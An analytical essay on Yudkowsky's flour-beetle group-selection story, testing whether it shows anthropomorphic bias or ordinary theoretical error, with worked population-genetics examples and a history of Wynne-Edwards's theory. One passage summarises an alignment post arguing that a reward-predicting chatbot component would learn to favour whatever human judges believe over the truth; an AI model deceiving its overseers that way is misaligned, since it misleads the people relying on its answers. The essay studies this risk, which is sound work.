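# The Beetle Story in AI Risk Arguments: Anthropomorphic Bias or Ordinary Theoretical Error?

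## The beetle story and the argument built on it

In the 1970s the biologist Michael J. Wade kept laboratory colonies of flour beetles and repeatedly selected for colonies with few adults. Cannibalism was among the traits that changed. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), used the result in an argument about prediction. An earlier generation of biologists had expected animals to limit their breeding for the good of the group. Yudkowsky argued that they had projected a human preference onto natural selection, and that people make the same mistake when they expect an AI to choose the solution a decent person would. The beetle story is his account of the experiment together with this moral. Some readers who went back to Wade's paper found that the account differs from it in places.

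### Selection, optimizers and training

Animals vary, and their offspring inherit some of the variation. Under natural selection, a variant becomes more common if its carriers leave more surviving offspring. Nobody supervises this process, so a gene spreads only if its own effects lead to more copies of it in the next generation.

Biologists distinguish two levels at which this can happen. *Individual selection* is change in gene frequencies because some individuals leave more offspring than others in the same group. *Group selection* is change in gene frequencies because some groups survive, or found new groups, more often than others. The two can favor opposite traits. For example, foxes might live in separate valleys, each with its own rabbits. A fox that raises two cubs instead of four leaves more rabbits for every fox in its valley, including those that raised four, so the genes of foxes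 with larger families become more common within the valley. Yet a valley of moderate foxes may outlast one whose foxes ate every rabbit and starved, and its young may settle the empty valley. Whether moderation spreads depends on which effect is larger.

*Reproductive restraint* means having fewer offspring than one could raise, to the benefit of others who share the food supply. The group selectionists of the beetle story were biologists who explained traits by their benefit to the group. They wrote before about 1966 and included Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton. They expected predators to practise reproductive restraint so that the population would not outgrow its habitat and exhaust its prey.

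The idea of an *optimizer* links foxes to AI. An optimizer is any process, thinking or not, that repeatedly keeps whatever scores higher on some measured quantity, called the *selection criterion*. A dog breeder who keeps the fastest puppies is an optimizer whose criterion is speed. Natural selection is one too, although it has no breeder and nobody chose its criterion.

The usual way of building an AI system today does the same. A neural network has a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. In *gradient training* (also called gradient descent), a program runs the network on some examples and computes a numerical score for the results. It then calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the score, shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that most improves it, and repeats the process with new examples.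 The designers' hopes affect training only to the extent that the score reflects them.

### The story in two essays

Yudkowsky first told the story on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, asks the reader to picture someone designing a toy ecology for fun, like a model railway. If the toy foxes kept eating all the toy rabbits and then starving, the designer would get annoyed and install something to limit the foxes' breeding. Nature has no such designer. In Yudkowsky's telling, the group selectionists wanted the tidy result anyway and went looking for a way in which evolution might deliver it. They found one in populations split into mostly isolated groups, where the restrained groups would crash less often and send out more colonists. (The foxes are a stand-in; he says that he has forgotten which species the dispute was really about.)

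Several readers objected in the essay's comments that many animals, including elephants and lions, have few young at a time. Yudkowsky replied that he could not fit every caveat into a series of blog posts, and that delaying reproduction to have more offspring over a lifetime differs from giving it up for the sake of others. An addendum to the essay makes the same distinction, explaining that an animal that produces four big eggs instead of eight small ones because more of its young survive that way is not sacrificing anything for others.

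In Yudkowsky's account, group selection almost never overpowers individual selection in nature. About a decade after the controversy, Wade therefore created suitable conditions artificially by repeatedly selecting insect populations for low numbers of adults. The adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae," rather than breeding moderately so that all had food. Yudkowsky calls this outcome "massively obvious in retrospect" and thinks it shows how much a human sense of beauty had influenced the earlier predictions.

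The second telling, *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Yudkowsky, August 2008), spends less time on biology and more on the mental process behind the error, which he calls anthropomorphism. This report uses the narrower term *anthropomorphic bias* for the part of it that matters here, which is predicting a non-human process by asking what a human would do or want in its place. Both essays later went into a book, and the edition on the website Read the Sequences keeps the sentence about eggs and female larvae unchanged.

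### The argument in five steps

Put together, the two essays contain this argument:

1. The group selectionists predicted that predators would evolve reproductive restraint.
2. The prediction came from what a human being would prefer, and the theory of group selection was an addition made afterwards to support it.
3. Actual selection for small groups produced cannibalism, which the group selectionists had not considered.
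4. A mind that searches by its own preferences does not generate the options it ranks low.
5. Human expectations are therefore no guide to what an optimizer unlike a human will produce, and this holds for AI as well.

Nobody disputes that Wynne-Edwards and others predicted restraint. The claim about where the prediction came from is much bolder, since it concerns what several scientists were thinking. Yudkowsky defends it in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* by imagining a biologist who says outright that evolution will make predators limit their breeding because that is how he would do it himself. Everyone would see the flaw. The real group selectionists gave a respectable mechanism for the same conclusion, but Yudkowsky charges that they first reached it by the bad reasoning and then substituted the mechanism. He gives an evolutionary explanation for this habit. Our ancestors gained by persuading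 others that the tribe's interest required what they themselves wanted, and sincere belief makes people more persuasive, so humans are good at convincing themselves that almost any standard favours their own preference. Neither essay quotes a group selectionist on how he came to the idea, so the case rests on the theory itself, which was complicated and had a pleasant conclusion.

Wade's experiment lets Yudkowsky answer a possible defence of the old biologists, that they had simply overrated the strength of group selection. That would be a mistake about a quantity and would reveal little about human wishes. Yudkowsky anticipated this defence. In the original wording of his 2008 essay, which *What Values May an AI Learn?* by the pseudonymous alignment writer Towards_Keeperhood (2026) reproduces at length, an imagined critic asks how anyone could have known before the experiment that group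 selection would lose. Wade supplied the group selection himself, so its weakness in the wild could no longer explain a failure. If restraint still did not appear, the group selectionists must also have been wrong about what group selection would produce when it was strong enough to have an effect. Yudkowsky brings in preference at this point in the argument.

To explain why nobody had thought of cannibalism, Yudkowsky turns from beetles to people. Suppose a tribe knows that food will soon run short. Someone may propose that each couple have only one child. Nobody proposes that all couples have as many children as they can and then hunt and eat each other's, especially the girls. Nor does anyone propose hopping everywhere on one leg or chewing off their own toes. There are too many possible responses for a brain to examine each one, so it goes more or less directly to the acceptable ones.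 Yudkowsky treats the brain as a device for generating solutions that rank high by its owner's preferences. This works well when the owner is deciding what to do, but it causes trouble when the owner is predicting what some other process will do, because options rank high or low only relative to a particular optimizer. The owner then chooses among predictions that no longer include the correct one.

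*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* also argues that when a question has very many possible answers, most of the work lies in finding one that deserves attention, and comparatively little in checking it later. A hypothesis chosen because it was attractive has skipped most of that work. People could in principle still weigh it fairly afterwards, but Yudkowsky thinks they seldom do.

The first essay barely mentions AI. It ends by recommending evolutionary biology as training for anyone who wants to think clearly about "other weird mindish processes that do not work like you do." In the comments, one reader asked whether Yudkowsky was preparing his audience for a discussion of AI, and he told another that he had a professional reason to find the old theory tragic. He summarised the thinking he had in mind as the belief that "optimizing for criterion X" will bring wonderful results, when the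 real result is cannibalism. By 2008 he was open about his purpose. *Anthropomorphic Optimism* compares the biologists with people who, when told that an AI need not work as they do, respond with a reason why any AI must. Near the end, he says there is "a fairly heavy subtext here about Unfriendly AI", his term for a powerful AI whose goals are not good for people.

Yudkowsky says in the 2007 essay that people calmly trying to work out the result of selecting for small groups would have thought of cannibalism, or something equally ugly, long before they thought of restraint. The essay therefore does not support the stronger conclusion that the products of an alien optimizer are beyond human prediction. Yudkowsky rejects the method of starting from an outcome one would like and asking how the optimizer might reach it. He recommends starting from the selection criterion and asking what would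 satisfy it. Later uses of the story sometimes blur this difference, which matters because an engineer who can predict what a training criterion rewards is in a much better position than one who cannot.

### Two concessions

Yudkowsky weakens the argument, or at least narrows it, by granting in 2007 that group selection for restraint was "possible but very difficult" rather than mathematically impossible, and by giving a condition under which it would work. The 2008 essay goes further and calls the required conditions nigh-impossible, and the original wording says it was very nearly impossible mathematically for group selection to overcome individual selection. But the milder 2007 statement is the one he backs with an inequality and a simulation. If that statement is right, the group selectionists described a real mechanism but misjudged when it is strong enough to matter, and people can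 make that mistake without wanting the mechanism to prevail.

Yudkowsky makes the other concession in a parenthesis in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. After saying that different optimizers search in different orders, he adds that natural selection has no obvious search order in this case, since a mutation for restraint and a mutation for cannibalism "seem around equally simple". Mutation would then be about as likely to produce one as the other. The difference arises afterwards, when the cannibals' genes replace the restrained breeders' genes in the population. So the beetles illustrate a human search that leaves out a low-ranked option, but not an alien search that finds strange options first. In this example, evolution differs from the biologist in which variant wins, and a person can work out the winner by comparing how many offspring each kind leaves.

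### Later uses of the story

The beetle story has circulated for years on forums where people discuss AI risk, though its uses are easy to overcount. GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the forum LessWrong, lists more than ninety posts and comments that link to the 2007 essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, dated from November 2007 to July 2026. Ten are threads welcoming new members, which suggests that the essay served as introductory reading. Some are about AI, such as "Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial" from February 2024, while others, such as "What is the group selection debate?" from 2010, are by their titles about biology. A link shows only that a writer pointed to the essay, and the writer may have done so for its account of group selection rather than for the beetle story.

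Two later authors do retell the experiment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), uses it more to describe an outlook than to defend a prediction. "Deep atheism" goes beyond disbelief in God to a distrust of nature, institutions and intelligence itself, none of which can be assumed to favor the good. The beetles appear near the beginning, alongside parasitic wasps and old elephants that starve when their last teeth fall out. Carlsmith also connects them with Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide", in which humans meet an alien species that eats its own children and considers this the core of morality. He then applies the distrust to AI, and to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and do it. In Yudkowsky's view, that hope has the same fault as the hope for restrained foxes, since in both cases someone wanted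 the world to contain a source of goodness and found a reason why it should.

Among those who retell the story, Carlsmith checked the paper Yudkowsky cites, and he notes in a footnote that he could not find the reported result there. A commenter on the 2007 essay had also said that its report of Wade's study was not completely accurate.

In his essay, Carlsmith also makes a more general criticism that bears on the claim about the biologists' motives. He distinguishes the rule that people should believe according to the evidence from particular judgments about how much something deserves trust. He thinks Yudkowsky conflates the two and often treats people who disagree with him about the facts as if they had broken the rule. Carlsmith does not apply this criticism to the group selectionists, but it fits their case, because Wynne-Edwards may have followed the evidence as he saw it and been wrong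 about population structure.

Towards_Keeperhood's retelling is more technical. It appears in a post from *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment*, a series on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The post analyses an imaginary chatbot with a component, the critic, that learns to predict how much reward human judges will give a proposed answer. Judges punish statements they can see are false, but they also make mistakes and miss some falsehoods. A critic that favours whatever the judge will believe therefore predicts the reward better than one that favours the truth, and the post argues that it is about as simple to learn. The post uses the beetle story to warn readers who feel that such a system would naturally learn to value honesty or to follow instructions as intended.

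Towards_Keeperhood then says that the lesson "directly carries over to other alien optimizers like gradient descent." This is a larger step than it looks, because the alien optimizer is no longer the same thing. In 2008, Yudkowsky was addressing people who made assumptions about how a finished AI would reason, and the alien optimizer was the AI. In the 2026 post it is mainly the training process, and the question is what kind of system that process will produce. Towards_Keeperhood also extends the lesson to trained systems, while allowing that current language models seem to inherit a human-like order of search from the human text they learn from. The two applications need separate defence, since a training process may be very unlike a human mind and still produce a system that resembles one.

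The post also sums up the lesson by saying that evolution does not look for solutions in the order that people do. Yudkowsky's parenthesis about equally simple mutations removes that part of the argument from the beetle case. The post also repeats the sentence about female larvae without mentioning the doubt that Carlsmith had published two years earlier.

### Two objections

One objection is that the group selectionists' wishes had little to do with their error. Whether restraint can spread depends on how much it harms the animals that practise it, how much it helps their neighbours, and how often those neighbours carry the same genes. A biologist without a theory relating these quantities could easily have supposed that whatever helps a group will evolve in it, regardless of how he felt about starving foxes. The economist Barkley Rosser, then editor of the *Journal of Economic Behavior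 and Organization*, made a similar point in the comments under *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, writing that Wynne-Edwards did not know the conditions for selection at higher levels and that the biologist George Williams rightly corrected him in 1966. Yudkowsky complained in the same thread that amateurs who invoke group selection always arrive at something beautiful and never do any mathematics. If the missing mathematics is enough to explain the error, then it was an ordinary theoretical mistake that better theory can correct, and it gives no special reason to suspect anthropomorphic bias in forecasts about AI.

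The other objection is that what Wade measured explains the beetle result, without any theory of alien minds. He selected for low numbers of adults, and a colony whose members eat eggs and larvae will tend to have fewer adults. Reproductive restraint would also have reduced the number of adults, but selecting on that number does not favour restraint over cannibalism. The group selectionists had also made their prediction about wild predators whose groups persist by not running out of food, not about colonies that a scientist keeps because they contain few adults.

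## Why restrained breeding usually loses to unrestrained breeding

Within every group, restrained breeders become a smaller share of the population because their unrestrained neighbours have more offspring. But groups with many restrained breeders may grow faster than other groups. A small invented example puts numbers on both effects.

### Two groups of a hundred animals

Suppose a species lives in two groups of 100 animals each. Every animal either restrains its breeding or doesn't, and all its offspring do the same. Food lasts longer where restrainers are common, so each animal has 10 offspring plus 5 times the restrainers' share of its group, but restrainers have one fewer than this. Each animal therefore has 14 offspring in a group made up entirely of restrainers, compared with 10 in a group with none, so restraint is good for the group.

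If one group of 100 starts with 80 restrainers and another group of 100 starts with 20, restrainers make up half of the population. In the first group, the bonus is 4, so unrestrained animals have 14 offspring each and restrainers have 13. The 80 restrainers have 1,040 offspring in total and the other 20 animals have 280, so the restrainers' share falls from 80% to 78.8%. In the second group, unrestrained animals have 11 offspring each and restrainers have 10, so the restrainers' share falls from 20% to 18.5%.

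The share of restrainers has fallen within each group. But across the two groups combined it has risen from 50% to 51.7%, because restrainers produced 1,240 of the 2,400 young. The group with more restrainers produced 1,320 young and the other only 1,080, so the first group now counts for more in the total.

If the groups instead start with 55 and 45 restrainers and everything else stays the same, the share of restrainers again falls in both. This time, the groups produce such similar numbers of young (1,220 and 1,180) that the overall share also falls, to 48.0%.

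| | Groups start at 80% and 20% | Groups start at 55% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring in the first group (restrainer / other) | 13 / 14 | 11.75 / 12.75 |
| Offspring in the second group (restrainer / other) | 10 / 11 | 11.25 / 12.25 |
| Restrainers' share of the first group afterwards | 78.8% | 53.0% |
| Restrainers' share of the second group afterwards | 18.5% | 42.9% |
| Restrainers' share of the whole population | 50% → 51.7% | 50% → 48.0% |

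Even the gain from 50% to 51.7% is temporary if the two groups never mix. The overall share of restrained breeders rises to about 59% in the eighth generation and then declines, because the better group soon makes up most of the population and restraint is becoming less common within it. For restraint to last, something has to keep producing new groups that differ from one another.

### The condition for restraint to spread

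The example follows from a general rule that takes a few lines to derive. Let x be 1 for a restrainer and 0 for any other animal, so that the average of x is the restrainers' share of the population. Let w be an animal's number of offspring. Each parent contributes its x to the next generation w times, so the new share is the average of w times x, divided by the average of w. Subtracting the old share gives

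change in share = Cov(w, x) / average of w

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities tend to be high in the same animals. George Price published this way of writing natural selection in 1970. It requires no theory of groups. A trait spreads if the animals that carry it have more offspring than average, for whatever reason.

In the example w = 10 + Bp − Cx. Here p is the restrainers' share of the animal's own group, B is the benefit (5) and C is the cost (1). The constant 10 is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

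Cov(w, x) = B × Cov(p, x) − C × Var(x)

where Var, the variance, measures how much a quantity differs from one animal to another. All members of a group have the same p, so p and x can vary together only through differences between groups, and Cov(p, x) is simply the variance of p. Restraint therefore spreads only if B × Var(p) is larger than C × Var(x), or

C / B < Var(p) / Var(x)

The ratio on the right is F_ST, the share of genetic variation that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if all groups have the same composition and 1 if every group consists of a single type. With half the population restrained, Var(x) is 0.25. Groups that are 80% and 20% restrained each lie 0.3 from the average, so Var(p) is 0.09 and F_ST is 0.36. Groups at 55% and 45% give a Var(p) of 0.0025 and an F_ST of 0.01. The ratio of cost to benefit is 0.2 in both cases, so restraint spreads in the first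 case and declines in the second. The break-even point is an F_ST of 0.2, with groups at about 72% and 28%.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, reprinted on Read the Sequences, states the same condition, C/B < F_ST, without deriving it. Rogers's *Group Selection by Selective Emigration* (1990) derives c/b < F_ST/(1 − F_ST) from Price's equation. The two conditions look different because Rogers measures the benefit as the rise in the group's average after subtracting the restrainers' cost. In the example, that benefit is 4 rather than 5, and the break-even F_ST is again 0.2.

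Biologists also call this condition Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton, who published it in 1964 with genetic relatedness instead of F_ST. Goodnight (2005) argues in *Multilevel selection* that the quantity Hamilton called relatedness is more generally the proportion of variation that lies among groups. Relatives living together are one source of such variation.

The gain between groups can be separated from the loss within them, as Wade (1985) does with Price's equations in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*. In the 80/20 case, the faster growth of the better group adds 3.0 percentage points to the restrainers' share, and competition inside the groups takes away 1.3. In the 55/45 case, the gain is less than 0.1 points and the loss is 2.1. Each restrainer gives up the same amount of breeding and provides the same benefit in both cases, but when the groups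 are nearly alike, almost as much of that benefit goes to unrestrained animals as to restrainers.

If animals form groups of n at random, F_ST averages 1/n, or 0.01 for groups of 100. Chance alone would therefore produce about as much difference as in the 55/45 case. The 80/20 groups are six times as far from the overall average, and something other than chance would have to create and maintain that difference.

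Small groups that exchange no members drift apart genetically over the generations, but a little migration undoes much of the effect. Sewall Wright, a founder of population genetics, analyzed the standard case in which migrants to each group come at random from the whole population. For animals that breed true, F_ST then settles near 1/(1 + 2M), where M is the number of migrants a group receives per generation, as long as migrants are a small part of the group. Two migrants per generation hold F_ST at about 0.2, and ten hold it near 0.05. Group size does not appear in the formula, so two migrants per generation have as much effect on a group of 1,000 as on a group of 100.

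### The simulation behind the 2007 essay

Yudkowsky gives no measurements of C, B or F_ST for foxes or any other predator. He bases his judgment that the condition is hard to meet on a simulation of altruists, meaning animals with a trait that lowers their own fitness (roughly, their expected number of surviving offspring) and raises their group's. In the simulation, the trait lowers an altruist's fitness by 3%, and a group made up entirely of altruists has twice the fitness of a group with none. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of the animals that die. With these values, the population ends up as a lasting mixture of altruists and selfish animals.

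The mixture is sensitive to the model's settings. If the groups have 50 members instead of 25, or the cost rises from 3% to 6%, the selfish type takes over the whole population. If the benefit is halved, the selfish type ends up with either all of the population or a large majority. When the cost exceeds 10%, group selection works only in groups of around five. Yudkowsky reports no run with a different rate of migration.

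The essay refers to "this simulation" without naming who made it, and LessWrong's reference entry *Group Selection* repeats the figures, also without naming its makers. In the LessWrong post *Group selection update*, Phil Goetz identifies the mathematical model as the work of Henry Harpending and Alan Rogers, who published it in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* in 1987 as "On Wright's mechanism for intergroup selection". Rogers's 1990 article extends that model and explains why the simulation behaves as it does.

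Rogers found that an altruistic gene spreads only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds a number of the same order as the group size. In the simulation, the benefit is 1 (a doubling of fitness) and the cost is 0.03, so the ratio is about 33, which is above a group size of 25 but below one of 50. Doubling the cost or halving the benefit lowers the ratio to about 17, below 25. The rule gives only a rough threshold, but it accounts for all three failures: groups of 50, the doubled cost, and the halved benefit.

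Group size matters because an altruist in a group of n receives about 1/n of the benefit it creates. If groups form afresh at random in each generation, altruism spreads only when this share exceeds the fitness the altruist gives up, so that the altruist itself gains overall. Rogers tested whether more realistic migration would lower this threshold by simulating groups of ten in which altruists gave up 10% of their fitness and migrants went either anywhere or mainly to nearby groups. The threshold stayed within a factor of two of its value under complete mixing. He estimated that relatives migrating together might make it up to three times easier for altruism to spread, which is still a small factor compared with the size of most groups.

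This work helps explain two features of the simulation. In the model, successful groups benefit by sending out more emigrants, but other groups have only a limited number of places for them. As altruists become common, their emigrants increasingly compete with one another and the benefit per altruist shrinks, so a population can settle at a mixture of altruists and non-altruists. Migration hurts altruism by making groups more alike, but helps it by giving successful groups more places to fill. In Rogers's results the second effect is slightly stronger, so more migration helps altruism a little, contrary to what most biologists had assumed. The simulation's 20% migration rate is therefore probably not why the altruists lost.

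Reproductive restraint is a kind of altruism that requires an especially large sacrifice. A bird that gives an alarm call runs a small extra risk, but a fox that raises two cubs instead of four gives up half its offspring. By Rogers's rule of thumb, a wholly restrained group of 25 foxes would have to send out roughly 13 times as many young as an unrestrained group, and a group of five would have to send out three or four times as many. The rule assumes small effects on fitness, so these figures indicate only the scale of the problem, but they support Yudkowsky's view that the condition is implausible for foxes.

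Goetz rejects the argument because the model's groups have a fixed size and never die out. He holds that group selection is the elimination of groups, and that the conclusion is therefore built into the mathematics. A commenter replied that selection needs only differences in reproductive success, and that groups sending out more emigrants are reproducing more. The commenter is right about the definition, but Goetz has a point about the history, because the group selectionists relied heavily on the extinction of unrestrained groups, which the simulation leaves out. According to Rogers, theoretical work found that selection by extinction matters only if groups are small and migration between them is low, so including it would not have made restraint win in most species.

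Goetz also objects that the models add up a fixed contribution from each altruist, whereas a Greek phalanx is formidable if all its soldiers hold the line and nearly useless if only 99% do. Rogers agrees that his assumption of additive gene effects is restrictive and says that his results underestimate the force of group selection. Goodnight lists a dozen laboratory studies of selection on groups, including Wade's beetle study, and reports that all of them produced a significant response, often far greater than the classical models would suggest. These studies are good evidence that the models underestimate group selection in general, but weaker evidence about wild foxes, because in the experiments a scientist decided which groups would found the next generation.

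Biologists have revived group selection in other forms since the 1970s, but its strength is still unsettled. *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* (Bowles, 2006) estimates that early human groups probably differed enough genetically for lethal competition between them to affect the evolution of altruism. *Simulation of group selection models*, a researcher's summary of his own simulation study, concludes that genetic group selection cannot override individual selection under realistic conditions in humans and most other animals.

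### Maynard Smith's haystacks

The mathematical case against the group selectionists began in 1964, two decades before the simulation, when the British biologist John Maynard Smith published a short paper in *Nature* with a model of mice that live in haystacks. A single fertilised female settles in each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mix and mate at random, and fertilised females settle in new haystacks. Some mice are timid and others aggressive. A haystack with only timid mice sends out more young than any other, so timidity is good for the group. But in a haystack with both kinds, the aggressive mice entirely replace the timid ones before any leave.

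Under these rules, timid mice come only from haystacks whose founders carried no aggressive gene. In a simplified version, each haystack starts with two mice, every mouse breeds true, and half of all mice are timid. A quarter of the haystacks then start with two timid mice, half with one of each type, and a quarter with two aggressive mice. Aggressive mice take over the mixed haystacks, so three quarters of all haystacks send out only aggressive mice. For timid mice to remain half of the population, an all-timid haystack must produce three times as many young as each of the others.

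David Sloan Wilson, an evolutionary biologist who did much to revive group selection, later objected that Maynard Smith had assumed the decisive step. The model assumes that aggressive mice completely replace timid ones in every mixed haystack, however small their advantage and however short their stay, instead of calculating how fast they gain. If timid mice still made up 40% of a mixed haystack when the mice left, a pure haystack would need to produce only 1.4 times as many young as the others, not three times as many.

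The objection refutes any general claim that altruism cannot spread in this way. In the example with two groups of 100, restrainers gave up about one offspring in fourteen and still made up 67% of the better group after nine generations, so it would have been badly wrong to assume that they lose completely. But restrainers decline much faster when restraint reduces their offspring more. If it halves the number of offspring, restrainers who begin as 50% of a mixed group fall to about 3% after five generations. Maynard Smith's assumption is therefore close to the truth for foxes that halve their litters.

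The model also assumes that mice mix completely between rounds. This works against timidity, because a haystack's descendants never stay together long enough to build up a difference from the rest. Wade criticized the early models for this in 1978, as Goodnight recounts. In Wade's own experiments, a successful group founded new groups without mixing with other groups, so differences between groups could accumulate.

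### Benefits that selection produced and benefits that came along with something else

The argument so far concerns traits that actually reduce how many offspring their carriers have. The American biologist George Williams, in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, questioned whether many of the supposed examples were traits of this kind. He distinguished group benefits produced by selection among groups from those that are only by-products of what individuals do for themselves. A herd of deer may escape wolves because each deer is fast. The herd benefits, but selection favoured speed because slow deer were eaten, and it would have done so even if the species had consisted of a single herd.

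Small families may also evolve without group selection. *Group Selection*, a set of lecture slides by Rogers (2013), describes an 1887 experiment on a red-shafted flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The experimenter removed the eggs as the bird laid them, and she laid 71 in 72 days. A flicker normally stops at eight to ten. She can evidently lay many more, but stopping early may help her raise more young rather than protect the population's food supply, as with Yudkowsky's animal that lays four big eggs instead of eight small ones. If more chicks survive from nine eggs than from fourteen, the smaller clutch spreads by individual selection, and any relief for the food supply is a by-product. C in the rule is then negative, and there is no sacrifice for group selection to explain.

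Comparing groups is therefore not enough to show that group selection is at work. Herds with many fast deer will grow faster than herds with few, so splitting the total change into a part between groups and a part within them will attribute some of the change to the groups. Goodnight describes a statistical method, contextual analysis, that avoids this mistake. It tests whether the composition of the group still affects an animal's success once the animal's own trait is known. Composition has no such effect in the simple deer example, since a fast deer does equally well in either herd, but it does in the example with the restrainers, where every animal gains from having restrained neighbours, whatever its own type.

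Williams added a rule for doubtful cases, quoted by Goodnight, that biologists should assume natural selection in its simplest form is enough to explain a trait until there is clear evidence to the contrary. In practice, this means trying individual selection before group selection. The rule put the burden of proof on group selectionists, who had often seen that a trait benefited the group and concluded that it evolved for that reason. But the rule is only a way to choose between explanations, so it cannot show that group selection was absent in any particular species.

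### The missing comparison

The group selectionists were right that a population of restrained breeders could outlast one that ate all its prey. Rogers's slides list what group selection requires: groups must differ, the differences must affect how often groups die out or how many emigrants they send out, and new groups must resemble the old ones. These conditions are often met, so group selection often operates. But it is usually weaker than individual selection, because groups tend to differ less than individuals do and may last for many generations, while individuals are replaced in each one.

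The group selectionists argued that restraint benefits the group (B > 0) and mistakenly treated that as enough for restraint to spread. They never compared the benefit with the loss inside the group. They needed to show that C/B was smaller than F_ST, which would have meant estimating how much restraint reduces an animal's reproduction relative to its neighbours and how much groups differ in their share of restrainers. The two examples with 100 animals per group have the same benefit, but restraint spreads in only one of them.

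Darwin had already described the conflict between the two levels in 1871. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* quotes him as writing that a man ready to sacrifice his life for his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature". Darwin still concluded that tribes with many such men would win, because he judged the advantage between tribes to be much greater than the disadvantage within them. He considered both effects but had no way to calculate which was larger. Neither did Wynne-Edwards when he published his theory in 1962, since Hamilton's rule appeared in 1964 and Price's equation in 1970. This helps explain why he made no exact calculation, but it does not excuse leaving out the loss within the group altogether.

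The rule contains only numbers of offspring and shares of groups, so a biologist who leaves out the cost term will get the wrong answer whatever anyone hoped for, and whether the predicted trait is charming, repulsive or dull. The LessWrong entry gives a dull example, the sex ratio. Imagine that mothers in one group each have two sons and two daughters, while mothers in another each have one son and three daughters. Both groups have equally many children, but the second has 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren. Anyone who looked only at the benefit to the group would predict a large surplus of daughters. But where males are scarce, each son fathers more young than a daughter bears, so a mother who has sons gets more grandchildren than her neighbours, and in humans the numbers of boys and girls at birth stay nearly equal.

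Few people would find a world with three daughters to every son especially beautiful, and the prediction of such a ratio fails for the same reason as the prediction of restrained breeding. The entry calls group selectionism a clear-cut case of the dangers of anthropomorphism, but the arithmetic alone explains the error in its own example. The arithmetic doesn't explain why the biologists omitted the comparison.

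## Whether wishful thinking explains the mistake

The group selectionists may have neglected the loss within groups because they liked the conclusion they reached without it, or because hardly anyone in their field was used to calculating it. We would expect their other writing to differ depending on which explanation is right.

If wishful thinking led the biologists to their mistake, they should mostly have credited groups with pleasant traits, such as small families and peaceful ways of settling disputes. They should not have thought of uglier ways to limit numbers, just as Yudkowsky says they did not think of cannibalism. They should also have resisted the later mathematics, because it counted against a conclusion they wanted to keep.

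If the error was an ordinary one, biologists with no wish to see nature as gentle should have made it too. The same reasoning should have led biologists to propose cruel traits as well as kind ones, and also traits that no one would care about either way. Most of those who made the error should have changed their minds once someone produced a model.

### How Wynne-Edwards arrived at his theory

Vero Wynne-Edwards was an English zoologist who taught in Montreal for fifteen years and then held a chair at Aberdeen. Mark Borrello's biographical entry *Wynne-Edwards, Vero Copner* traces the theory to Wynne-Edwards's work on birds. In the late 1930s he studied fulmars, a kind of seabird, and was interested in sexually mature birds that did not breed. At a congress in Basel in 1954 he proposed that slow-breeding birds had evolved ways of controlling their own numbers. He developed the idea in a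 book of about 650 pages, *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962).

This history fits badly with step 2 of Yudkowsky's argument, in which the biologists predicted restraint because they wanted it and then looked for a mechanism. Wynne-Edwards started from the fact that some birds bred slowly or not at all, and tried to explain it. He may still have chosen the explanation he found more attractive.

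Darwin had supposed that every species tends to increase until hunger, predators, climate or disease stops it. Wynne-Edwards thought that many animals stop well before that, and explained why at a New York conference in November 1966, in a paper printed in *Genetics* (Glass, 1968). On the Scottish island of Rhum, managers could kill a sixth of a herd of about 1,500 red deer every year without shrinking it. Wolves living on such a herd could therefore take about one deer in 2,000 on an average day without shrinking it. They could probably kill more easily enough, but would then have fewer deer to eat in later years. Similarly, beavers can fell only one aspen stem in 7,000 a day without running out of trees, because an aspen needs perhaps 20 years to reach a useful size. Beavers always appear to have far more food than they need.

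Hunger comes too late to protect the deer or the aspens, so something else has to limit the animals' numbers earlier. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals compete for territory or rank instead of directly for food, and that only the winners breed. He called this conventional competition, because displays such as birdsong usually settle it without serious fighting. The displays would also reveal how crowded the population was. In an interview with Web of Stories, John Maynard Smith credited Wynne-Edwards with seeing that such a system requires selection between groups, a point that many who spoke of the good of the species had not made clear.

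Wynne-Edwards's most detailed evidence concerned the red grouse, a game bird that lives on Scottish moors and eats mainly heather. The heather seems to go on for miles, yet there is seldom more than one grouse to the acre. Over a few mornings around the end of September, the males compete for territories, and the losers become outcasts. In an average year, 63 of every 100 grouse alive in August are dead by the end of March. He estimated that 56 of those 63 were neither territory owners nor their mates.

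Food still mattered indirectly. After researchers fertilised 16 hectares of heather, the number of breeding pairs there rose from three to six, while numbers on a neighbouring untreated area did not change. When researchers shot territory owners, other males took their places, even well into the winter. Evidently, some grouse had been preventing others that were able to breed from doing so.

These observations support the claim that social competition decides which grouse breed, but they do not show that the competition evolved because it protects the food supply. To show that, Wynne-Edwards would have needed to compare grouse populations that limited their numbers with populations that did not, and to find that the first kind lasted longer or sent out more colonists. His paper contains no such comparison. A simpler possibility is that the moors held much less food worth eating than they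 appeared to, since grouse pick out the parts of the heather that are richest in nitrogen and phosphorus.

### Lack's explanation

The Oxford ornithologist David Lack had a rival explanation for low breeding rates. In Borrello's account, Lack argued that each pair of birds raises as many young as its food supply allows. Laying small clutches, as the flicker does, can spread if more of the young survive, but not merely because it keeps the population down. When birds become more numerous, more of them die, which limits the population even if the birds don't restrain their breeding.

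Wynne-Edwards objected in 1955 that Lack had confused fecundity with fitness, and that a population whose members bred as fast as possible would probably ruin itself eventually. This misses Lack's point, since Lack was counting the young that parents raise, not the eggs they lay. Lack also thought that a male claimed a territory for his own benefit, whereas Wynne-Edwards thought territories were part of a collective response to the food supply.

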